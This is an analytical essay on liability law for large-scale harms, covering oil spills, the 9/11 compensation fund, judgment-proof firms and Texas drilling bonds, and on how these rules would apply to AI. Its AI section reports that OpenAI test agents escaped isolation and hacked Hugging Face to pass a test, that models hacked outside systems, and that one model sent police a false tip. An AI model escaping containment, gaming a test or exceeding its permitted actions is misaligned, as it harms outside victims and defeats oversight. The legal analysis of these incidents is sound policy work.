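These figures are weaker evidence for liability than they look. They begin seventeen years before the Act, so some of the decline may have had earlier causes. The volume spilled in any year depends heavily on whether a large tanker breaks open, so a decade with little oil spilled could partly be luck. Public anger over the Exxon Valdez might have made shipowners more careful even without a new law. The figures also stop three years before the 2010 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, which spilled far more oil than the Exxon Valdez.

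The same Act introduced the new liability rules and the double-hull requirement for tankers, so total spill figures cannot show which had the larger effect. Timing might help separate the two effects. The liability rules applied to the whole fleet within a few years, while double hulls spread slowly as owners replaced old ships. A sharp fall in tanker spills in the early 1990s would therefore suggest a cause other than double hulls, though that cause could as easily be public anger as liability.

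Comparing tankers with other sources of spills would also help. The Act made the owners and operators of cargo ships and offshore wells liable for spills, but it required double hulls only of tankers. If spills from these other sources fell as much as those from tankers, that would suggest liability caused more of the decline. The Gulf blowout happened at a well whose operator faced liability under the Act, though a single accident proves little about the average.

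### Eleven days in September 2001

The US *Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act* became law on 22 September 2001, eleven days after hijackers crashed four airliners and killed 2,977 people. It gave airlines $5 billion in compensation and access to up to $10 billion in federal credit. It also capped each airline's liability for the attacks at the amount of its liability insurance. The aviation news site AVweb reported that American and United, whose planes the hijackers had seized, each had $3.2 billion of cover. Claims against the aviation companies eventually approached $30 billion.

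Two months later, according to the Congressional Research Service, Congress extended the cap to aircraft makers, airports and companies with a property interest in the World Trade Center, but not to the security firms that had screened the passengers. A commentary on the legal site FindLaw called the September law one of the largest tort reforms the federal government had ever imposed on the states.

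The same law created the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund for people injured in the attacks and the families of those killed. An official called the special master set each award and was not allowed to consider whether anyone had been negligent. Applicants gave up the right to sue the airlines, and taxpayers paid the awards. According to Szymendera (2024), in *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF)*, the original fund awarded $7.049 billion on 5,560 claims. Barry and Kwarta (2020), in *The September 11, 2001 Terrorist Attack and Litigation Aftermath*, report that about 98.5% of eligible claimants chose it. (Barry represented American Airlines in the litigation.)

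The fund worked well as a way to pay victims. The special master had to decide each claim within 120 days. Lloyd Dixon and Rachel Kaganoff Stern of RAND, a research organisation, found in 2004 that awards averaged $2.08 million. They thought the fund was almost certainly faster and more efficient than lawsuits would have been. But it paid substantially less for losses such as pain and suffering than juries had awarded in a sample of earlier air-crash cases.

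The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund closed to new claims in December 2003, but people who had breathed the dust at the crash sites kept falling ill. Congress reopened the fund in 2011 with a limit of $2.775 billion, and in 2019 it lifted the limits on total spending and extended the deadline for claims to 2090. By the end of August 2026, the reopened fund had awarded $18.56 billion, more than two and a half times as much as the original, according to its *VCF Program Statistics* (2026). In 2001, the Congressional Budget Office had expected compensation for victims to cost about $6 billion. The fund received about 900 new claims a month in 2025, up from 700 the year before, according to its *VCF 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

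Most of the people who sued settled, and the litigation lasted until December 2017. In 2010 the aviation companies' insurers settled $4.4 billion of property claims for $1.2 billion. In 2017 they settled the World Trade Center leaseholder's $13.7 billion claim for about $95 million. The cap was only one reason for these low figures. The leaseholder had also already collected $4.1 billion from its own insurers, which New York law counted against its claim. The two settlements totaled far less than the airlines' reported insurance, so the fund may have protected the airlines more than the cap did, because nearly all the families who could have sued chose it instead.

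No jury ever decided whether the airlines had been careless. A judge had ruled in 2003 that they owed a duty to people on the ground, and that hijackings were a foreseeable danger to those people even if nobody had expected this kind of attack. But the court never established what a careful airline would have done, and negligence law depends on findings of that kind.

The cap came too late to affect how airlines screened passengers before the attacks, but another clause could affect their later behavior. If terrorists attacked an airline in the following 180 days, the Secretary of Transportation could certify it as a victim of terrorism and cap its liability to third parties at $100 million, with the government responsible for the rest. Congress kept extending this protection, and the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* gives its final date as December 2014, thirteen years after the attacks.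 Meanwhile, the government had taken over passenger screening, so the airlines' security record cannot show whether weaker liability made them less careful.

The cap may have had a larger effect on other industries, by giving them reason to expect similar help. Suppose the firm in the earlier example carries $2 billion of insurance, and its insurer adjusts the premium to reflect its precautions. With full liability, the $30 million precaution saves the firm $50 million a year. If Congress would cap the firm's liability at its insurance cover, the precaution, which lowers the chance of an accident by half a percentage point, saves only 0.5% of $2 billion, or $10 million. Let s be the probability, in the firm's judgment, that Congress would impose such a cap after an accident. The firm takes the precaution only if

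(1 − s) × $50 million + s × $10 million > $30 million,

which means that s must be below 50%. If the firm carried only $500 million of insurance, s would have to be below about 42%. A cap tied to insurance cover therefore also rewards firms for buying less insurance.

Three American cases are too few to show how often a legislature would protect an industry after a disaster, and in two of them Congress made the industry pay more. The airlines also had an unusually good claim to sympathy, because terrorists had attacked them, the government had grounded their planes, and the country needed them to keep flying. But an AI developer could say much the same if terrorists used its model to build a weapon, particularly if hospitals and banks depended on its other models. Congress had also protected an industry before, through the childhood vaccine law. FindLaw compares the 2001 law with that one,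 which also combined protection from liability for companies with a fund for victims.

### Drafting before the disaster

Legislators who wait for a disaster may have very little time to draft a law. Superfund was passed two years after Love Canal, and its text was still unclear. *What Is the State of Arranger Liability Post Burlington Northern Santa Fe*, an article from the law firm Morgan Lewis, attributes the broad liability that early courts imposed under it partly to hasty drafting. A legislature working before a disaster could take more time to decide who pays when several companies share responsibility, such as a model's developer and the firm that deployed it.

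If the law took effect before the harmful conduct, courts would not have to decide whether it applied to the past. A legislature that acts late could avoid much of the kind of litigation Superfund led to by stating plainly whether the law covers earlier conduct, though this might not end the dispute. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made a former coal company pay for retired miners' health care, and the aluminium company Alcan argued that the decision also undermined Superfund. A district court disagreed, partly because Alcan's liability came from past actions linked to environmental harm.

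The exceptions in a liability law also need attention. The owner of a building near the World Trade Center sued the airlines under Superfund for the cost of removing toxic dust. The courts rejected the claim, partly because Superfund excuses pollution caused solely by an act of war, and they counted the attacks as one. The same exception in an AI law might excuse a developer when terrorists use its model, even if the developer had ignored obvious warnings.

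Passing a law early does not stop a later legislature from weakening it. Tort law already applied to the airlines on 11 September 2001, and Congress capped their liability within two weeks. But the cap left the airlines' insurance in place, so compulsory insurance may be the part of a liability law most likely to survive when a legislature rescues an industry. If a law already required each AI developer to carry $5 billion of cover, a similar cap would still leave that $5 billion for victims. It is unclear whether any insurer would sell a developer that much cover.

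According to RAND, a disadvantage of committing money in advance is that the government has less freedom to direct it to the most pressing needs after an attack. The illnesses caused by the World Trade Center dust show why that freedom matters. A law can preserve some of that freedom by specifying who must pay while letting administrators decide later which injuries qualify. When Congress reopened the September 11th fund, it tied eligibility to a list of illnesses that health officials could expand, and in 2012 they added more than 60 types of cancer.

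## Who is liable today when an AI system causes harm, and what would new bills change?

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI reported that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The harm was far smaller than at Love Canal or from the Exxon Valdez, but American law is unclear about who pays when an AI system does damage that nobody told it to do.

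The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that OpenAI was testing advanced models when the agents escaped a supposedly isolated environment and exploited numerous weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents carried out the attack. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) says they did it to pass their test. OpenAI was running its own models, so it was both developer and deployer.

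### What Hugging Face would have to prove

In a negligence claim, Hugging Face could easily show who caused the breach, because OpenAI has said the agents were its own. It would be harder to show that OpenAI was careless. A court would have to decide how well a careful laboratory would isolate its models, with few earlier cases to guide it. OpenAI might argue that nobody could have foreseen the escape. Hugging Face could reply that laboratories isolate models because they foresee that the models might get out. Each new incident strengthens that reply, and by the end of September, AI firms had disclosed several cases in which their models hacked government websites or outside companies, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports.

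Liability also depends on the type of loss. American courts often reject negligence claims from strangers for purely financial loss, where the defendant injured no one and damaged no property. Much of the harm from a computer breach is financial, such as the cost of paying staff to investigate it and rebuild systems. If the agents had shut down a hospital and patients had died, the patients' families wouldn't face this obstacle.

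OpenAI could also argue that Hugging Face's weak security contributed to the harm. Most states reduce damages by the claimant's share of the fault, so if Hugging Face lost $10 million and a jury found it 20% responsible, it would receive $8 million. Ordinary damages would cover only the harm the breach caused, not the worse harm it might have caused.

In a 2024 RAND primer, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey examined how American tort law would apply to large-scale damage from AI. They concluded that developers face significant legal risk if they take too few precautions, including while storing and testing their models, and that developers who fall behind the industry's leading safety practices are more exposed. But they also found substantial uncertainty about how courts would apply the law, and expected states to differ, particularly over harm caused by people who misuse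 a model.

Product liability is a poor fit for the Hugging Face breach because it generally applies to companies that sell or distribute a product, and OpenAI was still testing these models. It would fit better if a bank bought an agent that then damaged another company's systems. Senator Josh Hawley had cases like that in mind when he told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that agents are products and that their makers should be held responsible for reckless design.

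Hugging Face could also argue that testing such agents is abnormally dangerous, like blasting. If a court agreed, Hugging Face would not have to prove carelessness. But courts apply that rule to few activities, and a judge might hesitate to extend it to computer research.

### Hacking without a hacker

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, makes it a crime to break into a computer and lets some victims sue for their losses. But it requires intent, which legal experts cited in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) say is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. OpenAI intended to run a test, so the Act probably doesn't apply unless someone there also intended the agents to enter Hugging Face's computers.

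Law professor Gabriel Weil, quoted by Stanciuc, says an agent might do something for which a person could be prosecuted, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". When an employee harms someone in the course of their work, the employer usually has to pay under a rule called vicarious liability, even if it trained and supervised the employee carefully. An AI agent is not an employee or a legal person, so the company is not vicariously liable for what it does. The victim has to show that the company itself was at fault. If the company took reasonable care and the agent still caused harm, the victim may have no one to sue.

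Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of a standard American reference work on agency law, rejects the idea of closing this gap by treating an AI agent as a legal agent, someone who acts on another's behalf. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, explains DeMott's view that such a system is a tool, which its developer creates and its user deploys, and is not a legal agent of either. A company can still be liable for handling a tool carelessly, but on DeMott's account, victims would have to prove that it did, even if the tool is called an "agent".

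Since January 2026, California law has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from defending themselves by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Victims still have to prove the rest of their case, so the law helps them little when the company was careful.

Weil argues in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) that the law must change to hold companies responsible both for what their systems do and for catastrophic risks. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil writes that existing tort law does too little to deter very large harms, but thinks liability still suits AI because its harms will probably be easier to trace to particular systems and companies than some other harms.

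### Chatbots in court

The best-known injury suits against AI developers concern chatbots. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, and she sued Character.AI and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to go ahead, including a product liability claim. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* treats the case as a sign that courts are beginning to apply product liability to AI.

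The Florida ruling did not establish that the chatbot was defective or that it caused the death, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the claimant's account is true. The judge also distinguished defects in the app's design from the ideas in the chatbot's replies, which are harder to treat as a product. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle this case and several similar ones. The settlement meant there was no verdict on what a safe chatbot would look like, and no appeals court reviewed the Florida ruling.

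OpenAI faces similar claims. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued it in California in August 2025 over his suicide, and seven more suits over ChatGPT followed that November. OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT caused Raine's death and argued that he misused it.

Settlements can still influence developers, because a company that pays large sums to several families has a reason to change its product. But other developers learn little from them about what the law requires, so a firm that wants to meet the standard of care has to guess what it is, as firms do before a legislature has passed a law.

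Even a clear verdict in one of these cases would not settle the Hugging Face questions. The people who died had used the product themselves, and their families are claiming for deaths rather than financial loss and know whom to sue. A stranger harmed by an agent may have none of these advantages. *AI as a Product* mentions two difficulties that could arise in either kind of case. An AI system may keep changing after release, so there is no fixed design to judge, and developers, data suppliers, deployers and users may all have contributed to the harm.

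In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries because they expressed Google's own business activities, according to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026). Google could not avoid liability by saying that users know to check what AI tells them. The court's reasoning avoids the argument over intent because it treats the summary as the company's own statement. It is less useful when the harm doesn't come from a statement, such as when an agent breaks into a computer.

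### New liability for agents

Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy responded to the recent attacks with the AI Agent Accountability Act. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to a Chinese-language news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. Operators, the people or companies running an agent, would face criminal and civil liability if they knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Developers would face the same liability if they knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of hacking and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases against either.

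The test for developers favors victims more than Hawley's description suggests. Days before the bill came out, Hawley had spoken of liability for reckless design, and recklessness normally means ignoring a serious risk that you know about. But "reasonable safeguards" and "should have known" are the language of negligence, which is easier to prove. If the bill had applied to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI could hardly have denied knowing that its most advanced models might be able to hack. The case would have depended on whether the isolation it used was a reasonable safeguard.

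Murphy also wants executives to face possible prison sentences, which could deter them even if their company has no money left to pay damages. But the bill covers only hacking, so it would not help people who fall ill because an agent mishandled a chemical plant's valves or a model helped someone make a pathogen. The US Constitution also forbids retroactive criminal punishment, so the bill's criminal penalties could not apply to the July breach.

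Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act goes further by holding developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, which amounts to strict liability. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers. This would close the gap that Weil describes, at least for harms within the draft's scope. Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI's agents caused its losses, but not that OpenAI had built a poor enclosure. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, also urged Congress at the September hearing to adopt strict liability for AI developers, although Ohm thinks state tort law is flexible enough to handle many new cases.

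Strict liability could change a developer's incentives partly by leading more victims to sue. Suppose an AI agent causes a small company to lose $2 million, and a lawsuit would cost the company $1 million whatever the result. If the company has a 30% chance of proving that the developer was careless, it expects to win $600,000, so it doesn't sue and the developer pays nothing. If strict liability raises its chance of winning to 80%, it expects to win $1.6 million, and the lawsuit becomes worthwhile.

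The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, makes a similar argument for its model state law, which would make developers of the most powerful systems strictly liable when those systems cause catastrophic harm. It argues that victims cannot easily prove a defect or a lack of care when the evidence is inside a few laboratories. It also complains that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that build on their AI models. Such a contract does not normally stop an injured stranger from suing the developer, but it can require the smaller firm to reimburse the developer afterwards. The smaller firm then pays for harm caused by a model that it can do little to test or fix.

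An earlier proposal, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, which Hawley introduced with Senator Dick Durbin, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. Developers could be liable for a defective design, a missing warning or a broken promise about the product, and could also face strict liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Deployers would be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Victims could sue individually or as a group, and the U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue.

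The AI LEAD Act would let a deployer ask the court to be dropped from a case if the developer was available and solvent, so an injured person would turn to the deployer mainly when the developer could not pay. The Act would also apply to harm that occurred before Congress passed it. Developers therefore have some reason to consider the bill when deciding how carefully to test a model today, depending on how likely they think it is to pass.

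Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* adds that a court could infer a design defect without proof of a specific flaw, if the incident was of a kind that normally results from a defect and was not caused solely by something else. This resembles Ramakrishnan's suggestion that juries should be able to infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction. Such an inference would help victims who can see what an AI system did but not how its developer built it.

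The table compares these rules as they would apply to the Hugging Face breach if each had been in force at the time.

| Rule | What the victim must show | Would it reach the breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence (current law) | Carelessness that caused the harm | Perhaps, if a court accepts claims for financial loss |
| Hacking statute (current law) | Intent | Probably not |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | For a developer, missing safeguards and a hacking ability it knew or should have known about | Yes, if OpenAI's isolation fell short |
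| AI LEAD Act | A defect, a missing warning or another listed ground | Perhaps, depending on how courts treat a model under test |
| Draft CLAIM Act | Harm that the AI caused | Probably, if it covers models still under test |

The AI LEAD Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress, is more likely to cover unreleased models than ordinary product liability is. It defines a developer to include someone who designs or owns a covered product, whether for their own commercial use or for use by others.

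### California turns to reporting

In 2024, California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and allowed the state attorney general to sue them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later, he signed S.B. 53, which requires large developers to report their models' risks and the safeguards they use. The bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, deliberately moved the focus from liability to transparency, according to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025).

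Penalties under S.B. 53 are limited to $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. In the second case, the penalty is at most 0.1% of the damage. A firm that cared only about these penalties would not spend $30 million on a precaution to avoid one. But the limit does not cap what victims could win in a tort claim, so the law preserves most of the incentive that lawsuits already give firms to prevent harm.

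Schwarcz and Wolff approve of California's move from S.B. 1047 to S.B. 53 because they doubt, mainly for reasons to do with insurance, that more liability would make many AI systems safer. They think mandatory reports would show which incidents happen and which safeguards work. Better records would also make liability more effective, since victims need evidence of what a developer knew and courts need to know what careful developers do. California may therefore have given up less than the move suggests, provided that victims and their lawyers can see enough of what companies report.

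### When federal law overrides state law

Most American tort law is state law, so a federal law that overrides (or "preempts") state rules on AI could weaken liability even if it never mentions liability.

In June 2026, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would stop states from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The two representatives argue that AI's risks cross state lines and that people's protection should not depend on where they live, DLA Piper (2026) reports. Their draft would replace some of what states would lose. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes national requirements for safety plans, incident reports and outside audits, with civil penalties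 for developers that don't comply.

A civil penalty goes to the government, so it does not compensate victims. Ordinary negligence law would probably survive this override because it applies to everyone and does not target AI, but a state law modelled on the Future of Life Institute's proposal probably would not. If Congress passed the Great American AI Act without the CLAIM Act, states could no longer experiment with strict liability for developers, and federal law would not impose it either.

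Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would impose a federal duty on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. It would override certain state AI rules but let states adopt stronger protections. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) also notes that a savings clause, which lists what the override leaves intact, could preserve much of states' general consumer protection law.

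Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating another bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would require developers to design their most advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophes, let the government block the release of unsafe ones, and override state AI laws. The senators had published no text by mid-September. The bill's effect on victims would depend on whether they could sue a developer that breached the design requirement, and whether the override covered state tort claims.

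A federal system for approving AI models could leave liability in place or remove much of it, depending on how the statute is worded, as two Supreme Court cases on medical products show. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court held that a patient injured by a burst catheter could not sue its maker for negligent design under state law. Federal regulators had approved the device, and a federal statute overrode any additional state requirements, which the Court took to include tort duties. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a patient who had lost an arm keep an award against a drug maker, although regulators had approved the drug's warning label. Congress had not written a similar override for drugs.

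### The dispute over a liability shield

The Trump administration says it wants to keep developers liable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that liability for creators was the best guarantee of safety, and David Sacks agrees. In a CNBC interview that month, Bessent said OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face breach, and accused AI labs of warning about human extinction while asking the government for a "liability shield".

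On 9 October, the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, ordered companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy "any and all harm". Its statement followed Anthropic's disclosure that its models had sent a false tip to police during testing. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the task force did not say what would happen to companies that disobey. The statement also does not give victims a new right to sue, so what they can recover still depends on laws that may not cover harm caused by a rogue AI agent.

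AI executives signed a commitment to certain safety values at a White House event on 29 September. President Trump called the commitment "morally binding", and it includes layers of controls and audits. Even a promise that no court will enforce could affect a negligence case, because a victim could cite it as evidence of what the industry considers reasonable. A developer could cite it too, but the tugboat case shows that following industry practice does not always prove that a company was careful.

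OpenAI has supported limits on AI developers' liability. In its March 2025 proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan, it sought liability protections for companies that joined a voluntary partnership with the federal government, including protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. In 2026 it supported an Illinois bill that would have protected developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did $1 billion of property damage, provided the developer had published safety reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill.

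The Illinois bill would have weakened the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. A developer that had published its reports and was careless but not reckless would still have been liable for a small accident, but would have owed nothing for a catastrophe. In the earlier example, a $30 million precaution halves the chance of a $10 billion accident. Such a developer would have saved nothing in damages by taking that precaution, unless omitting it was reckless.

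Bessent's accusation is weaker when applied to all the laboratories, or to what their leaders said in September. Pringle notes that Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown also suggested legally binding safety standards, and quotes Sam Altman calling for government guardrails. Neither is a request for immunity. Bessent may have been thinking of medical devices, where federal approval did protect manufacturers. If so, Congress could address the concern without giving up safety standards by including a savings clause that preserves tort claims.

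### Europe changes its rules on 9 December

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, which the 1985 directive it replaces left unclear. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Member countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after that date.

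Under the directive, an injured person must prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Several provisions make this easier to prove:

- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and presumes a defect if it refuses.
- A court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned.
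- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

In Europe, breaking a safety regulation can therefore make a developer easier to sue, so regulation can strengthen liability rather than replace it. The directive also drops a provision that let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products at €70 million or more. Without a cap, victims of a catastrophe could recover much more, if the manufacturer had the money.

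A manufacturer can still escape liability if the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product was not enough for anyone to discover the defect. A developer might use this defence when a model has a dangerous ability that nobody could have detected. But developers often keep control of a model through updates, and the defence gets harder to use as tests improve.

Claims also expire ten years after the product goes on the market, or 25 years for some injuries that are slow to appear. This deadline can pass before a long-delayed harm occurs, although a substantial modification to the product restarts the period.

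The directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because it compensates people rather than companies and does not cover purely financial loss or damage to data used for professional purposes. Another reason is that OpenAI's agents were still being tested. The directive would be more useful to a family like Garcia's or the Raines, since it covers death and medically recognised psychological harm. People can claim even if they were not customers.

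In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The claimant would still have had to establish the fault. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European company in Hugging Face's position would therefore have to rely on the negligence law of the country whose rules applied, and countries differ on how far a stranger can recover financial loss.

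## What if the company responsible cannot pay?

A court can order a company to pay $10 billion, but victims cannot collect money that the company does not have. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that being judgment-proof also affects behaviour before an accident. Someone who owns $30,000 will treat a possible $100,000 judgment just like a possible $30,000 one, because either would take everything they own.

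Suppose the firm in the $30 million example is strictly liable, has no insurance and owns $2 billion. It still has a 1% chance each year of doing $10 billion of harm, but it can pay at most $2 billion, so its expected liability is only $20 million a year. By halving the risk, the precaution would prevent $50 million a year of expected harm to other people but save the firm only $10 million. That is less than the precaution's $30 million cost, so the firm leaves it out.

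Let A be the firm's assets, c the yearly cost of a precaution and d the amount by which it lowers the chance of an accident. If the harm would exceed A, a strictly liable firm takes the precaution only if

d × A > c.

If d is 0.5% and c is $30 million, the firm would need more than $6 billion. The size of the harm does not appear in the formula, so a firm with $2 billion would take no more care to avoid a $10 trillion accident than a $10 billion one.

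Negligence gives a firm with limited assets a stronger incentive to take the precaution. A firm that takes it owes nothing, so it saves the full 1% of its assets and needs only $3 billion in assets for the precaution to be worthwhile. A firm with $4 billion would take it under negligence but not under strict liability. This advantage depends on courts knowing which precautions to demand.

A shortage of assets also keeps harmful operations open. Suppose the operation is worth $60 million a year to the firm with $2 billion. The firm expects to pay $20 million in damages, so it gains $40 million by continuing. Society loses $40 million overall, because the expected harm is $100 million. A strictly liable firm that could pay in full would close the operation.

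Such a firm has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. Full cover would cost about $100 million a year, and $80 million of that would pay for harm the victims would otherwise bear. In Shavell's model, a firm that cares only about its average profit never buys cover for more than it owns, and a firm that dislikes risk does so only if its assets are large enough.

The economist T. Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990 that limited assets can also reduce what a precaution costs the firm. If an accident would bankrupt the firm, any money it had not spent on safety would go to the victims anyway. In the example, the firm spends $30 million on the precaution, which leaves $30 million less for the victims in the 0.5% of years when an accident still happens. This saves the firm an average of $150,000 a year, far too little to change its decision. If accidents still happened every other year, the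 victims would in effect pay half the cost of the precaution, and a poor firm might even take too much care.

Van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, object that sensible owners would pay out spare cash as dividends rather than leave it in such a firm, so each dollar spent on safety would cost them a full dollar. The dispute matters little for catastrophes because, as Shavell (2005) notes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, the subsidy shrinks as accidents become less likely.

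### Making the firm insure

Suppose a law now requires the firm to carry $10 billion of liability insurance. The table shows the firm's expected yearly costs under strict liability, excluding the insurer's own costs and profit.

| Firm's position | Cost without the precaution | Cost with it | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay $10 billion itself | $100 million | $80 million | Takes it |
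| Owns $2 billion, uninsured | $20 million | $40 million | Leaves it out |
| Must insure, and the insurer can see the precaution | $100 million | $80 million | Takes it |
| Must insure, and the insurer cannot see it | $100 million | $130 million | Leaves it out |

As in the earlier moral hazard example, the result depends on whether the premium reflects the firm's precautions. If it does, a firm with only $2 billion takes as much care as it would if it could pay for all the harm.

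If the insurer does not notice how careful a firm is, mandatory insurance can make the firm less careful than it was without insurance. Consider a second precaution that also halves the risk but costs only $5 million. The uninsured firm would take it, to save $10 million in expected payments. Once a policy covers everything, the precaution no longer saves the firm money, so the firm drops it. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility worth $200 million that must buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. It might cut back on inspections or staff training if its insurer would not notice.

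Even so, the mandate stops the firm from running an operation that is worth less than the harm it does. With either kind of insurer, the firm would close the operation worth $60 million a year, because keeping it open would cost at least $80 million a year.

One way to preserve more of the firm's incentive to take precautions is to make the insurance pay only after the firm has spent its own assets, a design that Trout attributes to Gabriel Weil. The firm would keep its first $2 billion at risk and buy $8 billion of cover above that. Even if the insurer could not observe the firm's precautions, the firm would take the $5 million precaution to protect its own money. If the insurer could observe the $30 million precaution, it would reduce the premium by $40 million. The firm's own expected payments would also fall by $10 million, so it would take that precaution too.

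### Texas drillers and their bonds

The best evidence on such requirements comes from oil and gas drilling in Texas, which has more than 8,000 operators, many of them tiny. A driller with little money could pollute or leave old wells unplugged, knowing that bankruptcy would limit what it had to pay. In June 2001 the Texas legislature passed a law requiring every operator to post a bond, which is a guarantee, usually bought from an insurer, to pay up to a fixed sum if the operator fails to meet its obligations. Farabee's *H.B. No. 2020*, a later bill to change the amounts, lists those then in force as $25,000 for an operator with ten wells or fewer, $50,000 for one with up to 99, and $250,000 for one with 100 or more.

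*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) measured the rule's effects using its staggered introduction. From March 2002, operators had to comply at their next annual licence renewal, in a month that the state had assigned and they could not change. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of operators that already had bonds with that of similar operators not yet due to renew.

According to Boomhower's online appendix, 28.3% of the smallest fifth of established firms left the industry in the year the rule took effect, up from 16.5% the year before. The rate for the largest fifth barely changed, from 7.0% to 7.1%. Departing firms abandoned about 16 unplugged wells a month before the rule and about three a month afterwards. Violations of water protection rules per lease fell by about 23%, and blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well) per active drilling rig fell by about 69%.

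The blowout figure is the least certain because it compares statewide counts before and after the law passed, so something else could have contributed to the fall. When Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison, the fall was still large, at 51%. The violations are stronger evidence. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that they fell noticeably among small drillers but not among large ones. This fits the theory, because large drillers could already pay for the damage they did.

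Only part of the improvement came from firms taking more care. The bond seller set its price according to a driller's finances and safety record, and many of the worst small operators left rather than pay. Most of their production moved to larger firms with better records, but some high-cost production stopped.

Texas shows that a legislature can impose a financial requirement on a large, established industry and see results within a few years. That is encouraging for adopting such a rule after a dangerous AI capability has spread. But Texas could refuse to renew a driller's licence, and AI developers generally don't need a licence. Insurers could also look up how often a driller had broken the rules, and they knew roughly what it costs to plug a well. They would find it much harder to estimate the damage a rogue AI agent might cause.

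### Moving the danger into a smaller company

Stricter liability gives a rich company a reason to hand its most dangerous work to a poor one. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) studies this incentive for hazards such as workplace exposures that cause disease many years later. The long delay gives a company time to separate the hazardous work from its other assets before anyone sues. The Missouri disinfectant company described earlier had distributed its money to shareholders five years before investigators found its drums.

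Ringleb and Wiggins tested the idea by analyzing statistically how many small firms entered American industries between 1967 and 1980. In a book chapter on the same research, they link changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in how quickly small corporations entered risky sectors. This evidence is indirect, because a new small firm in a risky industry need not have taken over work from a large one. Federal regulation of workplace safety also expanded in the early 1970s, which could have changed which firms found hazardous work profitable.

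*Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a study of toxic releases under American states' versions of Superfund, partly contradicts this. It found that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but that their number had not necessarily grown. It also found that strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe overall, after accounting for the possibility that states adopt it because of their pollution problems. Strict liability may therefore reduce harm even if some dangerous work escapes it.

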